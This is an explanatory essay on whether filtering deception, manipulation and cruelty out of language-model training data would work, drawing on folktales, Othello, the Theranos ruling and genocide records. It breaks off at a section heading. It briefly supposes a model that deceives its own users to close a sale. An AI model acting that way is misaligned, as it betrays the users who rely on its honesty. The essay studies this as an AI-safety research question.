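# Deception, manipulation and cruelty in ordinary text, and what removing them from training data would take

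## What it means to filter a training text by its source

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it. Developers train it on a very large collection of human writing, called the corpus, which usually includes web pages, books, news articles, computer code and forum discussions. The model gets its abilities from this writing, so some researchers try to make it safer by controlling what the corpus includes. The simplest way is source filtering, which means leaving text out because of who wrote it, which site it came from or which document it belongs to. They hope that a model trained without the work of liars, bullies and torturers will not lie, bully or torment anyone. But much of the lying and cruelty in human writing comes from people who do neither, such as novelists and court reporters.

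### How a model learns from text

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and feeds the model a stretch of them. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really did come next would have had a higher probability. For a text made up of tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

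L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The sum runs over every position t in the text. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so it is calculated the same way for a recipe and a ransom note. It has no term for whether a sentence is true or kind, or whether the writer approved of it.

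The easiest way for a language model to reach a low loss is to continue whatever kind of text the context has begun. In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on the Alignment Science Blog of the AI developer Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that a model needs some version of long multiplication to continue a worked answer to 347 × 28, and some version of the people in a story to continue the story. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Predicting this ordinary office story well requires keeping track of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

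*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a model as producing, at each step, a range of possible next tokens and with it a range of characters who might be talking, which narrows as the text goes on. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant by reinforcing the responses that developers prefer in dialogues with users. Marks and colleagues think of this as refining one of the many characters the model can already simulate. They call this a useful mental model but are unsure how complete it is. If it is even roughly right, the assistant comes from the people in the corpus, so it makes sense to care who they are.

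### Deception, manipulation and cruelty

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a traditional definition close to this one, and nearly every part of it has critics. Some philosophers think deception can be unintentional. If Steffi mentions a talk on Lewis and the Christians, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis, they hold that she has deceived him, while many others would say that she has only misled him. Some would also count it as deception to keep a person in a false belief he would otherwise have dropped, or to hide part of a newspaper so that someone never learns of an earthquake.

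A person can deceive without lying. Pavel knows that Trofim distrusts him, so to make Trofim think he is going to Minsk, he truthfully says he is going to Pinsk. Nobody could find the deception by inspecting the sentence.

Purpose is harder to use as a condition when the speaker is a machine. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of deception based on outward behaviour, which is systematically inducing false beliefs in others to achieve some goal beyond conveying the truth. This definition leaves open whether the model has beliefs or intentions. The survey also reports a stricter definition, from game theory and causal reasoning, that includes intention and belief.

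Manipulation is influence that gets round someone's judgement, though philosophers disagree about how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The trickery account fits Shakespeare's Iago well, since he feeds Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions while posing as his friend. But it doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows what is going on and gives in anyway. A pressure account covers the teenager but not someone who uses only trickery. Counting either trickery or pressure as manipulation covers both cases, but doesn't explain what they have in common. Defining manipulation as "getting round judgement" can also be too broad, since a graphic warning about smoking works on the feelings and it is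 far from obvious that it manipulates anyone.

Cruelty is causing suffering with indifference or with pleasure. *CRUELTY, SADISM, AND THE JOY OF INFLICTING PAIN FOR ITS OWN SAKE* (2022) disputes that indifference is enough. It defines cruelty as a disposition to delight in making others suffer, which belongs to people more than to their acts, and it considers acts an unreliable sign of that disposition. Thomas Hobbes held nearly the opposite view. He described cruelty as having little sense of other people's calamity, and could not conceive that anyone enjoyed great harm to others for its own sake. Seneca defined cruelty as harshness in punishing, and called a taste for torture savagery or madness instead. The first definition, which covers both indifference and pleasure, is more useful for training text, where the indifferent official does as much damage as the gleeful tormentor. On any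 of these views, causing pain, as dentists do, is not cruel in itself.

### The argument for removing bad demonstrators

The safety argument for removing deception, manipulation and cruelty from training data comes from imitation learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system copies the recorded behaviour of a person, the demonstrator. A system that only imitates will do only what its demonstrators did, so it should not poison a well if none of them ever did. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes such a model as "exclusively trying to produce outputs from safe humans", but objects that there is no reason to expect it to be more capable than the people it copies. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) makes the same safety point more cautiously, in a discussion it labels informal, where it says that one should expect an imitator to act mostly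 as its mentor would.

Cohen and Hutter (2021) formalized and proved this intuition in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for more data. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge the whole time, its probability with the imitator in charge also has an upper limit. This makes the imitator relatively safe from disasters that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator. However, the proof requires a demonstrator who is available to answer, and a language model in use has only a fixed corpus and cannot consult its writers.

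Another limit is that safe examples are much weaker evidence of safe behaviour on a new task than on the one demonstrated. In the simulated driving experiments of *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), an idealised imitator is guaranteed to behave safely because all its demonstrations are safe. But after demonstrations in which cars always turned left or right, it could not drive straight ahead, and it also failed when the test switched from defensive drivers to aggressive ones.

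Applied to text, the argument is that some of the people who wrote the corpus deceive, manipulate or torment others. Removing their work would leave only decent people as demonstrators, so a model that imitates them would behave decently.

Filtering by source depends mainly on the assumption that harmful conduct is concentrated in authors, sites or documents that a developer can remove whole, without losing much else or leaving much of the conduct behind. This is plausible for some text. On a forum where fraudsters trade scripts for telephone scams, the writers are committing the fraud themselves, and a developer can remove the whole site without losing much useful text. The assumption gets weaker the more thinly the conduct is spread through other text, because each further cut then removes more good text with it.

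### Writer, narrator and character

In driving data, the demonstrator is clearly the person at the wheel, but in text, the word "author" can conflate three agents. The writer is the person who composed the text. The narrator is the voice that tells it, which in a memoir is the writer's own and in a novel may be invented. A character is anyone whose words or deeds the text presents. Marks and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they remark that continuing the story of Linda and David requires modeling those two as well as the story's implicit author.

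Take an invented line, from a novel by a scrupulously honest woman:

"Your brother asked me to keep the money safe for you," said Harlan, and he slid the brother's letter into the fire.

Harlan is lying, but the novelist and the narrator are not, and the narrator exposes the lie within the sentence. In training, the loss after "Your brother asked me to keep the money" falls if the model gives more probability to "safe", then to "for", then to "you". Those are Harlan's words, so each small adjustment makes the model a little better at producing what a plausible thief says to the person he is robbing. The loss is computed from the probabilities of the tokens and has no term for the novelist's honesty. A developer who correctly vetted every novelist in the corpus for good character would still keep this line.

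Harlan's lie is an example of depicted conduct, which is behaviour that a text shows, reports or teaches, whether or not its writer engages in or approves of it. The separable-sources assumption works where the depicted conduct is also the writer's own, as on the fraudsters' forum. In the novel the two differ, and a filter that goes by the writer checks the novelist's conduct instead of Harlan's.

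A defender of source filtering can reasonably reply that the novelist demonstrated how to write a novel, so a model that imitates novelists will write novels in which the villains remain characters. The model also trains on the narrator's half of the line and on the later chapter in which Harlan gets caught. A good predictor learns that men who burn letters in novels tell lies, which is much narrower than learning to lie.

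That seems right for fiction, but developers also deploy these models in conversation, where they speak in the first person to somebody who may believe them. Harlan's sentence has no narrator behind it there, so it is a lie. Moving from fiction to conversation changes the task, and safe demonstrations give the least assurance when the task changes. Whether any of Harlan's behavior carries over depends on which characters the context and the post-training elicit, and the training objective alone cannot settle that.

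### Knowledge, propensity and the place to cut

The dispute over Harlan depends on the distinction between a model's knowledge, which is what it can state, explain or recognise, and its propensities, which are what it tends to do when nothing forces the choice. A model that can explain to a worried daughter how a swindler wins an old man's trust has knowledge of deception, while one that tends to mislead its own users to close a sale, when it could answer honestly, has a propensity to deceive.

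Filtering aims to reduce a model's propensity to produce such text, but the same text may also help the model recognize it. An early sign of this comes from work on toxicity, which is rude, insulting, threatening or obscene language as scored by an automated classifier. Harlan is polite, so he is not toxic in this sense. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that removing toxic text made models less likely to produce it but also worse at identifying it.

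How a filter treats Harlan depends on the unit it acts on. If it filters by author or site, he stays as long as the novelist and her publisher are respectable. If it filters by document, the decision about him applies to the whole novel. A filter on passages of about 500 words could cut the scene and keep the rest of the book, but the book would then be missing the point where the reader learns of the theft. At the level of tokens, the smallest unit, a developer can keep Harlan's words as context but drop them from the loss, so that the model still has the lie in context when it predicts the burning letter but isn't trained to produce it. Blocking a site takes one decision, while filtering by passage or token requires judging every scene in the corpus in context.

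Developers mostly filter coarsely, by site, by word list or by a score for the whole document. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes earlier filtering as a matter of profanity checkers and blocked web addresses. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models for *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found these methods alongside classifiers that score text for quality or toxicity. Some newer classifiers, such as the one in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), try to distinguish text about a harm from text that is itself harmful, which is at least the right kind of distinction to apply to a novel.

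The older quality filters treated books differently. Stranisci and Hardmeier recount that, for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on Wikipedia, web pages that Reddit users had voted up, and a collection of books. OpenAI then used it to remove documents that were too unlike these sources, so books, including any with villains, were part of the standard for what to keep.

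## Fiction: deception and cruelty written by authors who do not practise them

Almost any collection of good books is full of villains, because most stories start when something goes wrong, and the simplest way to make that happen is to have one character wrong another. The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp worked this out in detail for fairy tales. In *Morphology of the Folktale*, he took 100 Russian tales and described each one by what its characters do. He grouped actions that play the same role in the plot into a single "function", no matter who performs them, so a dragon who carries off a tsar's daughter and a witch who carries off a small boy count as the same function. He identified thirty-one functions and held that they always come in the same order, although a tale can leave some out.

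### What is left of a tale without its villain

In the opening functions, somebody leaves home, somebody ignores a warning, and a villain finds out where the victim is. The villain then tries to deceive the victim to get hold of him or his belongings, which Propp calls trickery. The victim is fooled and unwittingly helps the villain (complicity), who then does the harm (villainy).

One of the tales has nearly the whole sequence. A mother tries to talk her son out of going fishing because he is still little, but he goes anyway. When she calls him home loudly, a witch hears her and imitates her voice. The boy comes to the voice, and the witch kidnaps him. Without the imitation, the boy's mistake and the kidnapping, the tale would be about a boy who goes fishing and comes home when his mother calls.

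Propp considered villainy exceptionally important because it sets the tale moving, and he regarded the seven functions before it as preparation. He listed nineteen forms of villainy. A servant girl cuts out her mistress's eyes and carries them away in her pocket. A tsar puts his daughter and son-in-law in a barrel and orders his men to throw it into the sea. A stepmother tells a servant to kill her stepdaughter while they are out walking. Villains who give such orders usually want the heart and liver as proof.

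The trickery is just as varied. A witch passes herself off as a sweet old lady and suggests a bathe in the pond. A dragon deceives a girl without a word by rearranging the wood shavings that were meant to show her the way to her brothers. In what Propp calls a deceitful agreement, the villain manipulates a man by pressure as well as trickery. He asks for something the man does not know he has at home, and the man agrees because he is desperately poor or his flock has scattered. Sometimes the villain has caused the trouble himself.

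A tale doesn't need a villain, though. Propp found many that begin with what he calls a lack, in which Ivan wants a magic sabre, a horse or a bride and sets out to find one. He treats a lack as equivalent to a theft, because the hero goes on a quest whether a talisman was stolen or he never had one. Every tale of the type he studied must have either a villainy or a lack.

His finding covers one kind of tale from one country, and longer fiction can start a plot in other ways. Much of the plot of *Robinson Crusoe* comes from a shipwreck and the shortages that follow. So a developer who cut every villainous act from a corpus would still have plenty of fiction, but would lose much of the fiction about how people treat each other.

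Filtering by author would not help with these tales either, because they come from oral storytelling and have no single author whose character a developer could check.

### Deception and cruelty in the folklore indexes

A much larger body of evidence comes from the American folklorist Stith Thompson, who catalogued the motifs of traditional stories, meaning characters, objects or incidents striking enough for people to keep retelling them. His index contains 46,248 motifs and sub-motifs from more than 614 collections, according to *Finding Trolls Under Bridges* (Yarlott, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022). Deception and cruelty each have their own chapter, K for "Deceptions" and S for "Unnatural Cruelty".

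The table shows some of the subdivisions. The examples come from Thompson's *Motif-index of folk-literature* (1955) and the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Motif Index of German Secular Narratives*, which applies his scheme to medieval German stories.

| Numbers | Subdivision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| K300–499 | Thefts and cheats | The raven with a cheese in its mouth |
| K700–799 | Capture by deception | The Trojan horse |
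| K800–999 | Fatal deception | A host invites his enemies to a banquet and kills them |
| K1000–1199 | Deception into self-injury | A liar brings enmity between friends |
| S0–99 | Cruel relatives | Bluebeard, the murderous husband |
| S100–199 | Revolting murders or mutilations | Murder with a poisoned apple |
| S200–299 | Cruel sacrifices | A child dies so that its blood can cure a friend |
| S300–399 | Abandoned or murdered children | A mother's illegitimate baby, left out to die |

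The motifs also appear in many parts of the world. For the cruel stepmother alone, Thompson cites versions from Ireland, Iceland, Italy, Greece, India, China, Japan, Korea, Hawaii, Cameroon and Jamaica, among others.

An index like this is good evidence that deception and cruelty are widespread and come in many forms, but it cannot show how much of the text they fill. Thompson left out commonplace things such as eating and sleeping unless there was something remarkable about them, which makes wrongdoing look more prominent than it is in the text. Indexers also record only some of the places where a motif occurs, which has the opposite effect. Alyami and Finlayson (2026), in *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, checked the entry for vipers in an index of that book. The folklorist who compiled the index had listed 12 pages, but a search of the text found at least 175 places.

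Two researchers have counted motifs in actual plots. Nakawake and Sato (2019), in *Systematic quantitative analyses reveal the folk-zoological knowledge embedded in folktales*, used the animal tales in a standard international catalogue of folktale plots. The catalogue has 462 of them, and they kept the 382 that came with a summary:

- 110 about wild animals
- 72 about wild and domestic animals together
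- 59 about wild animals and humans
- 35 about domestic animals
- 106 about other animals and objects

The catalogue's editors had already tagged the summaries with Thompson's motif codes. Nakawake and Sato counted how many codes came from each chapter of Thompson's index, including a repeated motif only once per plot. Chapter K, on deception, had the most, ahead of the chapters on wisdom and foolishness and on animals.

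K motifs were relatively common in plots with wild animals, with or without domestic ones, and rarer in plots with only domestic animals. Nakawake and Sato think this is because the tales pass on knowledge about which animals eat which. In one plot, a wolf persuades a goat to come down from a cliff and then eats it. They also checked whether Thompson had filed many deceptions under other letters, and found only seven such motifs in their plots.

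Deception is therefore ordinary material in this kind of tale. But the count covers motifs, so it doesn't show how many of the 382 plots involve a deception, or what share of the words do. The sample is also lopsided, with 293 of the plots found in Northern Europe and only 45 in Western Africa. Uther (2024) has since updated the catalogue from newer regional ones, but notes in *Introduction to the Revised and Supplemented Edition* that these too appeared mostly in Europe.

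### How Iago persuades Othello

In the fairy tales that Propp studied, the victim always accepts the villain's deceitful proposal. Shakespeare could not rely on that in *Othello*, where the audience has to believe that an experienced general could come to suspect his faithful wife within a single scene (act 3, scene 3).

Iago, Othello's ensign, is angry that Othello has promoted Cassio over him. By this point he has got Cassio drunk and disgraced, then advised him to ask Othello's wife, Desdemona, to plead with Othello to give him his post back. Iago therefore knows that Desdemona is about to plead for Cassio, and that her reason is innocent.

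Iago begins with a hint. Cassio is just leaving Desdemona when Iago and Othello come in, and Iago mutters, "Ha! I like not that." Othello asks what he said, and Iago answers that it was nothing. When Othello asks whether that was Cassio, Iago literally defends Cassio by saying he cannot believe that Cassio would "steal away so guilty-like".

When Iago and Othello are alone, Iago asks whether Cassio knew about the courtship. Othello says that he did and asks why it matters. Iago only repeats Othello's words ("Honest, my lord?", "Think, my lord?") until Othello demands to know what he is hiding. "My lord, you know I love you," says Iago. Othello agrees and says this is why the hesitation frightens him, because an honest friend must have a reason to pause, while a dishonest man might do it for effect.

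Iago still won't speak. He says that even slaves may keep their thoughts to themselves, and that his suspicions may well be wrong. He warns Othello against jealousy, which Othello had not yet mentioned. By now Othello himself is asking for the accusation, and Iago seems to be giving it reluctantly.

Iago then reminds Othello that Desdemona deceived her father when she married him, and Othello has to admit it. Iago apologises for loving Othello too much and suggests keeping Cassio out of his post for a while to see whether Desdemona pleads hard for him. Iago has already arranged for her to do so, and from here on Othello will treat her kindness as evidence against her.

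The physical evidence is a handkerchief, Othello's first gift to Desdemona. She drops it, and Iago's wife Emilia picks it up and gives it to him. Once alone, Iago tells the audience he will leave it in Cassio's lodging, because to a jealous man "trifles light as air" are as convincing as scripture. When Othello comes back demanding proof, Iago describes a dream that Cassio supposedly talked through in his sleep, and says he has seen Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief. By the end of the scene Othello has ordered Cassio's death, decided to kill Desdemona, and promoted Iago to lieutenant.

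Very little of the language in this scene is offensive. The coarse words come late, when Othello calls Desdemona a whore and Iago talks about goats and monkeys. Most of what Iago says before that is politely worded. He is far more offensive in the play's first scene, where he shouts racist obscenities under Desdemona's father's window. A filter based on a list of banned words would flag those obscenities but miss most of what Iago says to persuade Othello.

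Suppose a developer cut Iago's side of the persuasion and left everything else. Othello would enter the scene in love with his wife and leave it planning to kill her, for no apparent reason. The murder in act 5 would remain, as would the handkerchief, which Othello keeps asking about in later scenes. To fix this, the developer would have to cut Iago's scheming elsewhere too, and he speaks more lines than anyone else in the play. That would leave a soldier's marriage, a military posting to Cyprus and an unexplained killing.

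### Reporting a deception and showing how it works

One could replace the scene with a summary that keeps the plot: Othello's ensign persuaded him that his wife was unfaithful, and Othello killed her. A model trained on that sentence can learn that a lie caused the harm, but the sentence would not help anyone do the same.

The scene itself contains the manipulator's words, in an order that works, and the victim's reply to each one. It shows what Iago wants from every exchange, and techniques such as how long to hold back and when to tell the truth. As in the story of Linda and David, predicting the next line well and manipulating someone well both depend on what the other person believes.

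Folktales often summarize a cruel or deceptive act without describing how it is done. When they do describe a method, it is seldom worth copying. In a Lithuanian tale in Thompson's chapter on cruelty, a woman tries to get rid of her father-in-law by feeding him burned bread. He thrives on it, so she switches to underbaked bread, and he soon dies.

Realistic fiction usually has to show how a deception works. If a novelist writes only that a swindler persuaded a widow, readers will wonder what he said and why she believed him. If the answer is feeble, they will think the widow foolish or the novelist unskilled, so the persuasion has to be good enough that a sensible person might fall for it. A play usually has no narrator to summarise the persuasion, so an actor has to speak it. Cruelty in realistic fiction works in a similar way, since a convincing bully has to know what will hurt a particular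 victim, which the writer can imagine without having bullied anyone.

The same lines can teach someone to spot the technique. Iago explains the handkerchief trick to the audience before he uses it, and anyone who has followed the scene can more easily notice when a friend keeps hinting and won't say what he means. Because a manipulator and his target would learn from the same dialogue, removing what the manipulator could learn also removes what the target could learn.

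### Stories that punish the deceiver

A defender of keeping such stories whole can point out that they often show wrongdoing being exposed and punished. Thompson's scheme has a subdivision, K1600–1699, for deceivers who fall into their own traps, and a separate chapter, Q, for rewards and punishments, with entries such as "Impostor punished" and "Hypocrisy punished". In the last scene of *Othello*, Emilia works out what her husband, Iago, did with the handkerchief and reveals it publicly. He kills her for it, but his lie has been exposed, and the Venetians leave him to be tortured. A model trained on the whole play is therefore also trained on its condemnation of what Iago did.

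Some of that judgement comes in advance. Iago announces in the first scene that he is not what he seems, and he explains his plans to the audience as he goes. By act 3 he is marked as a liar as clearly as Harlan was with the burning letter, and a model may learn something just as narrow from his lines. This is an advantage of keeping the whole document, and someone who judged the persuasion scene on its own would miss it.

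But in many stories, deception is acceptable as long as the right person does it. In one of the animal plots, a sheep chases off a wolf by pretending that it eats wolves. Propp describes a cook or an archer who is ordered to kill a child but spares the child and brings back an animal's heart and liver instead of the child's. He deliberately deceives the person he works for, and everybody is glad of it. Thompson's scheme files this under K, as the compassionate executioner.

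Other tricksters have less excuse for their deceptions. Old Man Coyote, who makes the earth in the stories of the Crow people, is also a cheat and a scrounger. Yarlott and colleagues retell how he deliberately bungles a ritual for producing food so that his guests will feel guilty and perform it properly, giving him a free meal. When they later tell people that he got it wrong, he performs it correctly to discredit them. His tricks sometimes backfire, but he remains the creator of the world. Nakawake and Sato found a motif in their animal plots called "Liar rewarded by the apes".

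It is hard to say how often liars in folklore get away with it. Nakawake and Sato searched Thompson's whole index for motifs to do with deception and found 396 in chapter K, which covers deceptions, and only 34 in chapter Q, which covers rewards and punishments. These counts don't show how often liars are punished, because "Impostor punished" is a single entry however many impostors are punished in the tales.

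Even when the punishment comes, it can come very late. The medieval German epic the *Nibelungenlied* has 39 chapters. In the fifteenth, Hagen tells Kriemhild that he wants to protect her husband Siegfried in battle, and gets her to reveal the one spot where a weapon can wound him. In the sixteenth, he murders Siegfried by stabbing him there. Kriemhild kills Hagen in the thirty-ninth. A Victorian novel can put several hundred pages between a forged will and the forger's arrest.

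This delay matters because a model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. When training makes Hagen's false promise more probable, the context includes Kriemhild's trust in him but not his death. Developers also often cut long books into shorter pieces for training, so the promise and the death may never be in the same context. A model may well learn from the later chapters that traitors in epics end badly, but it could learn this thoroughly without becoming any less able to write false promises like Hagen's.

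The punishments add more cruelty. In the Grimms' version of *Snow White*, the queen who gave Snow White the poisoned apple has to dance in red-hot iron shoes at her stepdaughter's wedding until she drops dead, and the story doesn't suggest that the guests should object. Thompson's chapter on cruelty cross-references burning, strangling, beheading and flogging to death with the matching entries in his chapter on rewards and punishments. A developer who wanted to remove the cruelties but keep the punishments would often find the same act in both, done to a different victim.

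## History, journalism and court records

People who record real events have less freedom than storytellers to leave out wrongdoing, because readers consult a record to find out who did what to whom, and how. If a judge upheld a fraud conviction without describing the fraud, later courts could not tell what conduct the ruling covered.

### What a fraud judgment has to contain

A person who sues for fraud generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement, knew it was false and meant others to act on it, and that the person suing relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. In American wire fraud cases, which involve fraud by phone, email or similar means, prosecutors have to prove an intent to defraud and a falsehood that was material, meaning capable of influencing somebody's decision, but they don't have to prove that anyone relied on it. In both kinds of case, the court has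 to set out the false statement alongside the truth and show what the defendant knew.

Theranos was an American company that claimed to run fast, accurate tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. Separate juries convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, of defrauding investors. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) explained in *USA v. Holmes* why the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions. The table marks where she describes deception.

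| Pages | Subject | Deception described |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Introduction | In outline only |
| 8–10 | The company and its devices | Very little |
| 10–11 | The investor charges | Seven subjects of alleged false or misleading statements |
| 11–12 | Blood testing | Secret use of other companies' machines, and faked demonstrations |
| 12–13 | Money | False revenue and profit figures |
| 13–14 | Partners | False claims about the military, Walgreens and drug companies |
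| 14–15 | Patients | Advertising that boasted of accuracy (the jury acquitted Holmes on these charges) |
| 15–17 | Verdicts, sentences and repayment | None |
| From 17 | Mostly rules of evidence | Scattered references |

The part about investors is roughly 1,100 words long, and most of it compares what investors were told with the facts. One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani told him Theranos had generated $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense. The company's controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013. Another investor received documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015, a year for which Theranos reported less than $2 million in total income to the tax authorities.

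Nguyen also explains the methods. Theranos invited important visitors to a demonstration, put them in a room with one of its devices and let them believe it was testing their blood. The device was really running a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines. Holmes admitted putting the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies on reports that praised the Theranos device. In emails to the pharmacy chain Walgreens, she described these reports as the drug companies' own independent validation. The drug companies' representatives testified that they had not validated the technology or authorised the use of their logos.

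The evidence of what Holmes and Balwani knew is just as specific. Employees told them about the device's failures as they happened. In November 2013, when the company was spending up to $2 million a week, Balwani told Holmes that it was down to $15 million in cash. Several investors testified that knowing the truth about the other companies' machines would have affected their decisions.

A fraudster could learn from these pages how to fake a demonstration and reassure an investor. He would find less dialogue than in *Othello*, since Nguyen mostly summarises conversations, but he would know that the methods had worked on real people. He would also learn that Holmes was sentenced to more than eleven years in prison.

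If a developer cut the description of the fraud from the ruling, most of what remained would be about rules of evidence, and even that would be hard to follow. The judges decided that former laboratory directors had given some expert opinion in their testimony without going through the usual checks. They called the error harmless, partly because the jury had heard so much other evidence of misrepresentation. A reader needs to know what that other evidence was to judge whether they were right.

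Deleting the file would not remove the account from a corpus either. In December 2025 the court issued an amended opinion that contains the same history of the fraud. Balwani then asked the Supreme Court to hear his case, and the *Appendix* (2026) to his petition reprints the indictment and both versions of the opinion. The Supreme Court declined, as Field (2026) reported in *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

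### What legal collections contain and what courts take out

Developers can get text like this in bulk. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass et al., 2022) collects about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources. Court opinions make up nearly a third of it, with about 10 billion words in 4.5 million documents. Briefs and other court filings add about 7 billion words. Contracts are the next largest source and rarely describe wrongdoing, so the collection is less grim than criminal cases alone would be. The published figures give the size of each source but not how much of it describes deception or cruelty.

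Henderson and colleagues were interested in legal text partly because courts have long had to decide what to leave out of public documents. American federal courts remove dates of birth, account numbers and the names of children, but they normally publish the names of adult defendants. They generally let people who allege a sexual assault use a pseudonym such as Jane Doe. German courts leave all identifying information out of their published judgments. A judge can also seal a whole case from the public, but American courts rarely do this.

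Apart from sealing, these rules remove people's identities and keep what happened to them. A judgment may call a victim Jane Doe and still describe the assault in detail. A filter for harmful conduct would cut the description of the assault but have no particular reason to cut the name.

Software can learn some of the courts' practices for withholding names. American immigration appeals sometimes give an applicant's full name and sometimes only initials, and Henderson and colleagues trained a small model to predict which a paragraph should use. It scored about 80% on a measure that combines the share of relevant cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. When they added single sentences to short biographies, a sentence about torture or seeking asylum made the model more likely to recommend initials, while one about a criminal offence made it less likely. A filter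 of this kind could hide a torture victim's name and keep the account of the torture.

Even removing names can delete information that readers need. Henderson and colleagues point out that a blanket rule would remove both the case and the judge from "In *Brown*, Justice Warren wrote", and lawyers could no longer tell which precedent the sentence referred to.

### Testimony and orders from the Herero genocide

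Historians of an atrocity need to know what the perpetrators intended and what their victims went through, and one document seldom shows both. In January 1904, war broke out between the Herero people and Germany in the German colony that is now Namibia. That October the German commander, General Lothar von Trotha, ordered that all Herero men in German territory be shot or expelled. In the order's closing lines, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*, he wrote that he was certain his troops would take no more male prisoners. He added that he did not expect atrocities against women and children, who would "run away if one shoots at them twice", and that he wanted the troops to remember the German soldier's good reputation.

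The order is strong evidence of intent, like Balwani's message about cash in the Theranos case. But it was written in advance, so it cannot show what happened to the people it targeted. Historians have testimony for that. The 1918 report known as the Blue Book combined German colonial documents with sworn statements from about 50 African witnesses. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian quotes one of them, Samuel Kariko, who said that people in the camp died "like flies that had been poisoned", the small children and the old people first. The prisoners begged to go home, but the Germans refused, and soldiers took the younger women as concubines.

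Britain was at war with Germany in 1918 and had an interest in Germany losing the colony, so a sceptic has some reason to distrust the Blue Book. That objection doesn't apply to an order that the German commander issued fourteen years earlier. According to *The great General of the Kaiser*, several authors have denied that the order existed or played down its implications, although the Botswana National Archives holds the authentic text. The Blue Book's testimony could easily have been lost, because within ten years of its printing there were orders to destroy every copy in the British Empire, according to *Words cannot be found*, an annotated reprint.

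The archives would still have these documents if a developer left them out of a corpus. But a filter for cruelty would probably remove the order and Kariko's statement, because they describe shootings and dying children. It would probably keep an article arguing that there was never an extermination order, because that article might contain no violence at all. The model would then train on the denial without the evidence against it. If the developer removed the denial as well, the model might learn only that there had been a war.

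Keeping a historian's summary would be enough for many questions. A model could learn from it that von Trotha gave the order, but would be less able to tell a doubtful student what the order said or how anyone knows about it.

Perpetrators sometimes write documents to deceive their victims. In September 1941 the German occupiers of Kyiv put up notices ordering the city's Jews to report to a street corner with their documents, money, valuables and warm clothing, and threatening to shoot anyone who disobeyed. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, calls the notice a typical example of a trick used to deceive the victims. The warm clothing suggested a journey, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's summary of a German report confirms that the occupiers presented the operation as a relocation. The Germans reported killing 33,771 Jews in two days, according to Yad Vashem's *From a Report by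 Einsatzgruppen on the Extermination of the Jews*.

That report is valuable as an admission, but it also repeats a lie. It describes the killings as retaliation for arson, but German officers had decided at a meeting on 26 September to blame the Jews for explosions in the city. It also leaves out what the victims experienced. One survivor in Yad Vashem's *Murder Story of Kiev Jews in Babi Yar* describes climbing out, wounded, from under a pile of bodies.

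### Why killing takes up so much of the news

Historians mostly study an atrocity because it was important. Journalists also need something new to report every day, and they often choose wrongdoing. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Our World in Data, 2025) compared what Americans died of in 2023 with what the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website covered, using 15 causes that together accounted for about three-quarters of American deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in this group but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half.

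According to a methodology document of the same title (Acisu, 2025), the team searched Media Cloud, a database of online news, for words linked to each cause, such as "stabbing" and "manslaughter" for homicide. To leave out passing mentions, they counted an article only if related words appeared more than once, within 1,000 words of each other. This often cut the number of articles by half or more. When they repeated the searches on more than 200 American news sources, the proportions were similar.

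"More than half" is a share of the coverage of these 15 causes, not of everything newspapers print. The choice of causes also raises the figure, because the team took the twelve leading causes of death and then added homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, which get so much media attention. The study's most striking number, that terrorism's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, is also its least useful. The search could pick up articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, but the comparison used only the 16 people whom terrorists killed in the United States. The gap between homicide and heart disease is probably too wide for problems like these to explain.

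According to Our World in Data, heart disease is never news because it kills nearly 2,000 Americans every day. Each murder is a new event, with a victim who has a name and a life story, and readers are more likely to click on a story about it.

The news exaggerates how common killing is, so a developer could drop many murder reports without making the corpus a less accurate picture of the world. But journalists also report wrongdoing to expose it. Nguyen notes that news reporting revealed the limits of Theranos's technology in late 2015, which was before anyone faced charges. A filter that removed accounts of deception would remove those articles and keep the admiring profiles that had repeated the company's claims.

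### The wrongdoer's words in someone else's document

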